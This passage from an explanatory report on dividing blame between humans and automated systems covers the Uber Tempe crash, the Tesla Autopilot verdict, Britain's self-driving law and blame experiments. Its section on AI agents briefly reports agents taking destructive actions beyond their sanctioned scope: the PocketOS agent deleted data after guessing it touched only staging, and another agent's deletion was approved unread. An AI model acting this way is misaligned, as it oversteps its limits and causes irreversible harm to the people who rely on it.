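blameworthiness = [Pr(harm if they act) − Pr(harm if they take the alternative)] × (N − extra cost) / N

The first part is how much the act raised the probability of harm. If the alternative would have been just as dangerous or worse, this part is 0. The second part is a discount for the extra money, effort or danger the alternative would have involved for the person. The reviewer chooses N, which must be larger than any of these burdens. A larger N gives them less weight. The reviewer repeats the calculation for every available alternative and keeps the highest result.

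In one of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them, but it cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, a bystander who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five. The discount matters when the alternative requires a large sacrifice. A man who could have saved another only by giving up his own life gets a score close to 0 if the reviewer gives that sacrifice heavy weight.

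The Boeing's crew at Überlingen would score 0, because no alternative looked safer to them than descending.

Volvo simulated the Tempe approach with its emergency braking on and no reaction from the driver. It ran 20 versions, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. If the 20 versions were equally likely, the probability of a collision with the braking on was 3/20, or 0.15. With the braking off and Vasquez looking away, it was 1. Leaving cost aside, switching off the braking therefore gets a blame score of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

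The 0.85 is for a collision, and the figure for Herzberg's death would probably be higher, because people usually survive being hit at under 10 mph. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking was also designed to handle pedestrians only up to about 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that. An independent British test with a motorised dummy supports the general result, since the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

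Suppose that fixing the radar conflict would have cost Uber 20 on a scale where N is 100. The discount is (100 − 20)/100 = 0.8, and Uber's score falls to 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. With N at 1,000, the same cost lowers the score only to 0.83. The theory has no rule for choosing N, so a company and its critics could agree on every fact and still get different scores.

To score Vasquez, we also need the probability that an attentive operator would have avoided the crash. The NTSB gave no figure. Suppose it was 0.9 whether or not the braking was on. The probability of a collision, once Herzberg was crossing, would then be:

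| | Operator looking away | Operator watching |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's braking off | 1 | 0.10 |
| Volvo's braking on | 0.15 | 0.015 |

With the braking off, looking away raised the probability of a collision by 0.90. With it on, looking away would have raised the probability by only 0.135, and even a perfect operator could not have lowered it by more than 0.15. Uber's decision to switch it off made Vasquez's attention more than six times as important. Her looking away also made Uber's decision more important, because switching off the braking would have added only 0.085 to the probability if she had been watching.

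The scores of 0.85 and 0.90, like degrees of responsibility, are not shares of a total. Each party's score depends on what the other party did, and a reviewer who reports only one score will make that party look solely to blame.

### The same choices before the trip

The figures so far are based on Herzberg already crossing in front of the car. That is reasonable for measuring causal contribution, but when the car set out, neither Uber nor Vasquez could have known that she would be there. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness by the probabilities before the person acts, which guards against hindsight.

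Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators did meet jaywalkers, but a crossing as dangerous as Herzberg's was evidently rare. Suppose there was one in every 50,000 trips, a probability of 0.00002. Both figures then shrink:

- Switching off the braking scores 0.85 × 0.00002 = 0.000017, or 17 in a million.
- With the braking on, the operator's attention could change the probability by at most 0.15 × 0.00002 = 0.000003, or 3 in a million.

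With the braking off, as it was in Tempe, looking away for the whole trip gets a blame score of 0.90 × 0.00002, or 18 in a million. The 0.00002, or one in 50,000, is an estimate based on a single crash, and attentive operators may have prevented others, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

The formula leaves out how bad the harm is, so a 17-in-a-million chance of killing someone scores the same as an equal chance of denting a bumper. Low scores therefore don't show that hardly anyone was to blame, and reviewers have to account for severity themselves.

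The score also depends on how many trips a decision covers, so judging Uber one trip at a time leaves out most of the risk it created. Uber decided how its whole fleet would brake, while Vasquez controlled only where she looked on her own trips. Across 50,000 trips with nobody watching the road, the probability of at least one such collision would be about 0.63 with the braking off and 0.14 with it on, so Uber's score for the policy would be about 0.49. If operators watched the road half the time, the score would still be about 0.34. Even if Vasquez had looked away on all 73 trips she had completed on the route, her score would be only about 0.0013.

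Reviewers can assess blame using the probabilities a person should have had, as with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. For example, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not accept a drunk driver's belief that the drive was safe. After 73 trips without a disaster, Vasquez may have thought looking away was almost harmless, but her training had covered jaywalkers and the system's limits. Uber should have known more than she did, because it could see test results from its whole fleet and read the research on how people monitor machines.

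The measure leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act been unable to affect it. By that standard, neither Uber nor Vasquez intended the collision, because Uber would have switched off the braking, and Vasquez would presumably have looked at a phone, even if doing so could not have affected anyone's safety.

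### When the AI should have asked for help

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt this measure to systems in which an AI makes the easy decisions and refers uncertain ones to a person. They first compare the combined system with a person deciding everything alone. The blameworthiness of introducing the AI is how much it raises the probability of a wrong decision, discounted by the time or money saved.

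They then assign responsibility for individual errors. If the person alone would have decided correctly, the error was avoidable, and the AI and whoever designed its mechanism for asking for help are responsible. If the person would have made the same error, it was inevitable. In that case, the person is responsible if the AI asked for help; otherwise, the AI and the designer are.

Qi and colleagues hold the AI and its designer responsible for the error even though they accept that asking would not have prevented it. They judge each party by what it should have known, and they think an AI should always consider that a person might do better. This is blame without causal contribution, as with the colleague in the database case who approved a harmless change without reading it.

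They tested the scheme on chest X-rays. A weak image model handled the pneumonia diagnosis itself when it was confident and referred the other cases to a "doctor", which was a stronger image model. The combined system had an accuracy score of 0.831, lower than the stronger model's 0.896 alone. It made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the weak model had asked for help with only two of the inevitable ones. Under the scheme, the "doctor" is therefore responsible for two of the 158 errors, and the weak model and its designers for the rest.

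Their other example is less convincing. They replaced one of two people grading school essays with the language model GPT-4 and measured how well the new grades agreed with the original ones. Agreement was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they put the system's blameworthiness at 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. But this agreement score is not a probability, and the calculation treats the original human grades as correct, when some of the disagreement could be the human graders' fault.

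The X-ray study also provides little evidence about real doctors, because it used a model in their place. The model applies the same skill to every referral, while a doctor who receives three hundred confident suggestions a day may start accepting them without checking them. The scheme also has no rule for dividing responsibility between the AI and its designer. In practice the designer's organisation would have to answer for both, since the AI cannot pay compensation or change its own referral rules.

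The scheme would probably clear Vasquez in the Tempe case. It uses a person driving the car as the comparison, and Volvo's automatic braking was active whenever a person drove. With that braking, even a distracted driver would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg, so the scheme treats the error as avoidable and assigns responsibility to the self-driving system and the people at Uber who designed it. This accounts for the designers' role, which the prosecution left out. But it ignores Vasquez's job, which was to watch the road continuously without waiting for a prompt.

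The alert is another difficulty because it sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. It was technically a request for help, but it came too late for anyone to respond. A usable version of the scheme would count only requests that left a person enough time to act. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not cover sequences of decisions, and at Uber a series of separate decisions had removed the safeguards around Vasquez.

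### Is it fair to blame someone for a predictable lapse?

According to the research the NTSB reviewed, people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. An operator who was watching would have had a few seconds to respond, although the *Arizona State Law Journal* article asks whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly. Vasquez's harder task was to keep watching, hour after hour, a car that almost always drove itself correctly.

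Uber had good reason to expect lapses. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It made few checks, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, so it probably missed others. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. The company had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He also saw automation complacency in Uber's managers, who had dropped the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

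This does not by itself excuse Vasquez. A shop can predict that some of its staff will steal, but those who do are still to blame. The shop may also deserve blame for leaving the till open, but that does not reduce the thief's blame.

A predictable lapse is excusable when people cannot reliably do what the job requires. Almost anyone's mind will wander during a long shift in a self-driving car, so an operator who briefly drifted off would pass the substitution test. But playing a television programme is a choice, and Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones. If her lawyers were right that she was reading work messages, her choice was less selfish but still broke Uber's rule. In just culture terms, either choice looks more like at-risk behaviour than simple human error.

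The formula can reflect this difference if reviewers compare Vasquez with a realistic operator. Suppose an ordinary operator, whose mind sometimes wandered, would have missed Herzberg half the time. Using the phone then raised the probability of a collision from 0.5 to 1, so it scores 0.5 instead of 0.90. The remaining 0.4 is the difference between an ordinary operator and a very alert one, which Uber was better placed to reduce. Reviewers could also count the mental effort of long concentration as a cost, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow.

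On this view it was fair to hold Vasquez partly to blame, but not to treat her distraction as unrelated to how Uber ran its tests. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures were available before Herzberg died, at least in simpler forms, and they would have helped with daydreaming as well as phone use. Without them, the operator risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

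The engineer who approved the database deletion has a better excuse than Vasquez, because the engineer was trying to do the job. If managers can see in the company's logs that approvals arrive every few seconds late at night, they can predict that requests will be approved unread, just as Uber could predict that operators would get distracted. They could cap the number of approvals per shift, or have the system hold back any deletion that the engineer approves faster than a person could read it.

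## A jury's percentages for Tesla and a statute's rule for self-driving cars

Prosecutors in the Tempe case charged one person and never had to say how much of the fault was hers. In a civil suit over another fatal crash, in Florida in 2019, jurors had to assign fault by percentage. Britain has passed a law that would settle much of the question of who is at fault before a crash happens.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

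On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot a few miles from his home in Key Largo. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a distance from other cars, but the driver had to keep watching the road. Its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee had pressed the accelerator and was going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

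The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides agreed on. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert.

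In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. Each one disabled Autopilot, but he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using it. He had already received one strikeout on the final trip. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. According to the defence law firm WSHB, they did not dispute that McGee was inattentive, but argued that Tesla was independently responsible. They alleged three design defects. Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, according to the owner's manual, yet drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The car checked for hands on the wheel but did not use a camera to check where the driver was looking. Its emergency braking covered only objects in its own lane.

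They also blamed Tesla's marketing. Tesla had claimed in a commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", and the federal road-safety regulator later called the name "Autopilot" misleading. The connection to McGee is weaker, because there is no evidence that he saw the commercial, and he knew the car would not stop at stop signs and that driving safely was his job. But he thought it would brake for a parked car, and Fast Company reported that he said in 2025, "I trusted the technology too much."

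Tesla (2025) argued in a motion after the trial that McGee was the sole cause and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, according to Cases of Note (2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

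In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. She said the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

Tesla wants the court to throw out the verdict. Failing that, it argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution limits them to the amount of that compensation, about $43 million. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the threefold cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

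### How jurors reach a percentage

Under comparative fault, jurors first decide who was legally at fault for the harm and then give each of those parties a percentage. Trellis' *Special Verdict Form* reproduces the form from a California case over the death of Walter Huang, another Tesla driver. The form lists the parties, including the state's transport department. Jurors are to enter 0 for any party they did not find at fault, and the percentages "must add up to 100%".

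The shares must add up to 100 per cent because they divide a bill, and a court that charged both McGee and Tesla in full would collect the victims' losses twice. The total doesn't measure how badly anyone behaved. Because it is fixed, each share also depends on who else is on the verdict form. If the Florida jurors had been able to name a road authority for an unlit junction where other drivers also run the stop sign, Tesla's 33 per cent might have been lower for the same conduct.

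The form gives no method for calculating the percentages. A formula would have to combine how careless each party was with how much its carelessness contributed to the harm, and there is no agreed common unit for the two. The law leaves the weighing to the jurors, who do not have to explain it. An appeal court can consider whether the evidence supports a finding of fault, but it has little basis for deciding that 33 percent should have been 20.

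Small differences in the percentages can still decide whether an injured person collects anything. In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing from Tesla for his own injuries, according to Marquette University Law School, because those states bar claims by people who were mostly to blame. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so the bar did not apply to them.

### Other ways to get to 67 and 33

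Tesla's design is much less certain to have been a but-for cause of the crash than McGee's inattention. Both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, thought the stricter controls Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day and so prevented the crash. But she conceded that he might have reached for his phone anyway.

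A Shapley calculation gives 50 per cent each if both were necessary. If McGee would have crashed whatever Tesla did, it gives him 100 per cent and Tesla nothing. Neither result matches the verdict, but a juror who was unsure between them could get close to it. Let p be the probability that a better design would have prevented the crash. Tesla's average share is then

p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 0 = p/2

and a share of 33 per cent corresponds to p = 0.66. Nobody knows whether any juror reasoned this way, and the law does not ask them to. A civil jury decides whether the defect was more likely than not a cause, and from then on treats the answer as settled. At p = 0.4, Tesla's average share would be 20 per cent, but a jury following the law would make it pay nothing.

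To apply the probability-based measure from the Tempe case, suppose an attentive driver would have had a 0.02 chance of hitting the Tahoe, and a longer lockout after McGee's strikeouts would have cut the chance of a crash to 0.4. McGee's score is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and Tesla's is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Scaled to add up to 100, these become 62 and 38 per cent, close to the verdict. But if the lockout would have cut the chance only to 0.9, Tesla's share falls to 9 per cent. The answer depends almost entirely on what McGee would have done without Autopilot, which the experts could only guess.

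This measure also includes the expense and risks of each precaution. Braking for objects outside the lane adds risk because a car that brakes for a false alarm can cause a collision behind it, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would probably have been cheaper to build, since the car already held its cruise control to 45 mph off the highway and so could apparently tell one kind of road from another.

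A just-culture review would not assign percentages. McGee's decision to reach for the phone looks like at-risk behaviour, since many competent drivers do the same and he thought the car would brake. Restarting the car to get Autopilot back is harder to excuse, because he was repeatedly defeating a safeguard that had just warned him he was not paying attention.

The substitution test gives mixed results for Tesla's engineers. If no other maker's 2019 car had all the features the plaintiffs wanted, as Tesla says, then comparable engineers were building comparable cars. However, other makers used more cautious names with words like "assist". After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had also recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. I think industry custom is a weak defence here, because a whole industry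 can be slow to act on a warning. The strikeouts count against both parties because they show that McGee knew he was using the system badly and that Tesla had the data to know it too.

Punitive damages come closest to the just-culture idea of a sanction for recklessness. In Florida, Tesla argues, they require "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury imposed them even though it found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. Those findings are consistent, because a party can contribute the smaller share of a harm and still behave recklessly, and the jurors could not punish McGee, who was not a defendant. Whether Tesla's conduct was that bad is a fair question for the appeal, but it cannot be answered from McGee's 67 per cent share of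 the fault.

### How unpredictable are the percentages?

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before losing $243 million, according to Electrek (2026). But the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if one reckless customer can expose them to such sums.

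The split of fault explains little of the total award against Tesla, though. Had the jury blamed Tesla for half of the crash, the company would have owed about $22 million more in compensation, while the punitive award alone was $200 million. The percentage would matter more under the cap Tesla proposes, because each extra point of fault would add $1.3 million in compensation and raise the ceiling on punitive damages by $3.9 million.

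The Chamber's brief doesn't mention that jurors' percentages can reflect details no legislator would have thought of, such as a driver who keeps restarting his car to escape a lockout and a company that logs it 23 times. A rule written in advance would have to ignore most of these details.

### Britain's rule

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the British government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without someone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. Autopilot would fail this test because it needs a driver to watch it, and Uber's test car in Tempe would fail too.

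The person in the driving seat of an authorised car is its "user-in-charge" while it drives itself. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car runs a stop sign, the user-in-charge is not guilty of that offence, even if they were watching a film. They must still be fit and qualified to drive, and they commit an offence if they switch the system on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

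The immunity can end with a "transition demand", in which the car tells the person to take over within a set period. The government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- the person can perceive the demand and has long enough to prepare and take control;
- the car keeps driving safely in the meantime and gives a second alert when the time is up;
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

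After the period ends, the person is liable like any other driver, unless the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely. Uber's last-moment alert in Tempe would have fallen far short of these requirements.

Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic offence, without first showing that anyone at the company was careless. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to reduce future risk. Section 61, in the part of the Act called *Policing and investigation* (2024), states that it is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". Aviation separates safety investigation from blame in the same way.

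The immunity covers criminal offences. Compensation falls under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the new Act builds on, as Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* explains.

Most of this is not yet in force. Only general provisions took effect when the Act passed in May 2024. Since January 2026, the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have extended to software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the rules on permits for driverless passenger services followed in May, according to its *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Neither step brought in the immunity or the inspectors. The government also cannot authorise any car, so there can be no user-in-charge to protect, until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The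 statement was still a draft in September, when the transport technology association ITS UK supported it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

### Who is driving when an agent works?

Under the British rule, people can know before they get into the car what they will be held responsible for, whereas a jury assigns percentages only afterwards. But a user-in-charge who looks up, sees a pedestrian ahead and does nothing appears to keep the immunity, although most people would blame them. The rule also gives carmakers a reason to insist that their systems only assist the driver, because they then take on none of the duties of an authorised entity and the driver remains answerable for whatever the car does. The Act partly addresses this by reserving certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, but so far that provision is in force only for the purpose of making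 regulations.

McGee's crash falls in this gap. He was legally the driver for the whole trip, so the Act would have given him no immunity and would have left someone else to decide Tesla's share of the fault.

Most work with AI agents is more like driving with Autopilot than riding in an authorised self-driving car. In the database case, the agent proposed the deletion and the engineer approved it, so the agent never had sole control. Amazon's Kiro worked with its operator's own permissions, which made it even harder to tell who had control. A company could still borrow the British approach by listing the tasks an agent may do alone and accepting responsibility for them. For everything else, the engineer would answer only for changes that the agent handed over with enough time to read them, and the agent would not act without a reply. Under that rule, forty approvals in a shift, with two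 minutes for each, would not count as a proper handover, and whoever set the schedule would remain responsible.

Getting the agent to recognise when it has left its permitted tasks is harder. A car can check its position against a map of authorised roads. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, so by its own account it had nothing to hand over. A written rule about handovers would therefore not have stopped it.

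## Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines

People who divide blame after an incident may favour one side without noticing. If Madeleine Elish is right about what she calls moral crumple zones, they tend to blame the nearest human too much. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the organisations behind it.

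Her examples come largely from nuclear power and aviation. At the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a control-room light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish on why attention focuses on the pilot in such cases: if the autopilot did not malfunction in any way its certification process recognises, "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot".

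*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives two more reasons. The nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, and outsiders often notice a failure to step in before they notice other causes. An operator in a crumple zone may still be at fault, however. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams, calls such operators "potentially blameworthy" but says they could not have caused the harm without the technology around them.

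Accident histories cannot show how common the pattern is. They also cannot show whether observers are biased, because the operators in these cases did make mistakes and people who blamed them may have been partly right. Experiments can test for bias by keeping the behaviour the same and changing only whether a human or a machine did it.

### When the teammate is an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. One member was a human employee, who in some versions was the participant, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. An audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, but the story did not indicate which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100,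 with higher numbers assigning more to the employee.

| Employee and mistake | With an AI | With a colleague | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, discriminatory lending (experiment 1) | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Someone else, falsified client finances (experiment 2) | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Someone else, wrong file numbers (experiment 2) | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Participant, loans that clients could not repay (experiment 3) | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
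| Someone else, discriminatory lending (experiment 4) | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Participant, discriminatory lending (experiment 4) | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The employee got more responsibility alongside an AI in every comparison. Whether the mistake was serious or just caused another team some overtime made no significant difference.

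People also blamed themselves more when they worked with an AI. They put slightly more than half of the responsibility on a human colleague, but took about half or more themselves when the colleague was an AI, although nothing in the story suggested they had done anything wrong. They still blamed themselves less than they blamed others (56 against 64 in the fourth experiment).

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as working within limits set by others and therefore assume the human had the real choice. In the second experiment, participants rated the employee as more autonomous when the teammate was an AI, and this statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in the employee's responsibility. Two rival explanations failed: that AI teammates threaten people's self-worth, and that people see less of a mind in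 an AI.

The autonomy explanation is plausible but unproven. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that fit their earlier answers. Experiments that vary autonomy directly provide better support. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously. Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* held a supervisor more responsible for a supervised AI than for a fully autonomous one. If the autonomy explanation is right, the bias against humans could weaken as agents take more initiative.

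It is also unclear how much of the effect is a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues think the right answer was an even split, but a participant who took "responsible" to mean "should answer for it" had a good reason to assign less responsibility to the AI, since it cannot answer for anything. The slider also had a fixed total, so a score of 65 could mean that people blamed the employee more, or that they blamed the AI less, which raised the employee's share. All four experiments were about bank loans, and the researchers did not preregister them.

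### When a driver and a car both fail

In an earlier set of experiments, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In one kind of story, the main driver failed to swerve away from a pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role on a scale from 0 to 100, and the two drivers' scores did not have to add up to a fixed total.

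When both drivers failed, people blamed the machine less if it shared the car with a human than with another machine. As the main driver, its blame score was 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup. As the backup, its score was 53 behind a human and 68 behind another machine. The machine behaved the same way each time, so in these stories at least, the human's presence reduced the blame it received.

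Humans scored about 17 points higher than machines in the first two experiments, and about 11 points higher when people read realistic newspaper articles about the crash. In a repeat of the newspaper experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was under 3 points. That gap was still statistically reliable, but a reviewer could hardly notice a bias that small in a single case.

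Awad and colleagues also tested stories in which only the backup driver erred, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed. People blamed the driver that made the mistake, and the researchers found no reliable difference between humans and machines. People seem to excuse machines mainly when they can also blame a human for the same harm.

The closest test of Elish's claim is *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Participants rated the responsibility of a driver, the car and its manufacturer, as well as the driver's ability to take control in time. They put most of the responsibility on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder to avoid. This is more troubling than if they had not recognised the difficulty, because explaining it to a jury or a review panel might not be enough to correct the judgment.

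Other studies have found different results. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three experiments with 628 people on driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites research in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe one caused by a human.

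These results may be compatible if the bias against humans depends on a human having the job of supervising the machine. In the stories by Awad and colleagues, one driver was there to correct the other, whereas Meier and colleagues described humans and machines that each acted autonomously. The research on harsher judgments compared separate crashes, so people could not shift blame from the machine to a human beside it. This explanation remains a guess because no single experiment has tested all these conditions together.

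### When the AI was right

People blame the human more when the machine gets the answer right and the human overrules it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

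This differs somewhat from a moral crumple zone because the AI had not failed. The jurors seem to have used the AI as a kind of substitution test. They may have reasoned that if it could detect the bleed, a competent radiologist should have detected it too. That reasoning is fair only if the AI is reliable. An AI that marks half of all healthy scans as abnormal will catch many bleeds, but a radiologist would be right to doubt most of its warnings.

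Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes made them more lenient towards the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, a third of jurors who were told what proportion of the AI's "normal" results were wrong sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told.

Blame also depended on whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study from March 2026 with 282 mock jurors. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly cleared it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result available, nearly 75 per cent of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had first read the scan without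 the AI and then again with its result.

A second reading is some evidence of care, so the jurors were not necessarily irrational. But the researchers worry that radiologists will learn not to disagree with an AI, since a wrong disagreement counts heavily against them, and that patients will have unnecessary scans and tests as a result. An engineer who reviews an agent's warnings has the same incentive, because ignoring a good warning could lead to a post-mortem, while following a bad one may cause a day's delay that nobody investigates.

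### How much did the person add?

A reviewer who wants to correct for these biases needs some idea of how much the person really contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the outcome the automation leaves open. If the machine gives a recommendation Y and the person makes the final decision X, then

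person's share = H(X given Y) / H(X)

Here H is entropy, which measures in bits how hard something is to predict. The top line is the uncertainty about the person's decision once the machine's recommendation is known, and the bottom line is the uncertainty without that knowledge.

Suppose an agent labels half of all database changes "safe" and the other half "risky". An engineer approves 90 per cent of the "safe" changes and 10 per cent of the "risky" ones. Overall the engineer approves half of the changes, which is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so H(X) is 1 bit. Given the label, the remaining uncertainty is

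−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the engineer's share is 47 per cent. If the engineer followed the label 99 per cent of the time, the share would drop to 8 per cent. An engineer who always followed it would have a share of 0.

The person's share of responsibility depends mainly on how good the machine is by comparison. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, a rational person's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of a control room where the alerts are so reliable that the operator should always obey them. The operator's share is then 0, because the operator contributes nothing to the outcome, but the operator can still be blamed for it.

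The measure has some odd results. An engineer who ignored the agent and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent, because unpredictability raises the share whether or not it comes from skill. For an engineer who approves everything, both lines are 0, so the share is undefined. The measure also averages over many decisions, so it cannot show what the engineer contributed on one particular night. An engineer with a share of 8 per cent can still be a but-for cause of a deletion. The measure is more useful for its intended purpose, which is judging whether an approval step does any good. Douer and Meyer set aside the Chockler–Halpern measure because it scores a single known event after the fact, while they wanted to help people design systems.

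Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the theory with real behaviour by having 60 students play factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, helped by a red or green light from an automatic classifier. The researchers varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was.

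| Student's ability | Classifier's accuracy | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The theory fit the results well except when a weak inspector had a good classifier. These students trusted themselves too much and would have done better by following the light. In a second experiment, with 30 students, an equally capable classifier gave many false alarms because it was set to let very few defective items through. The students relied on it much less, and their share rose from 43 to 85 per cent.

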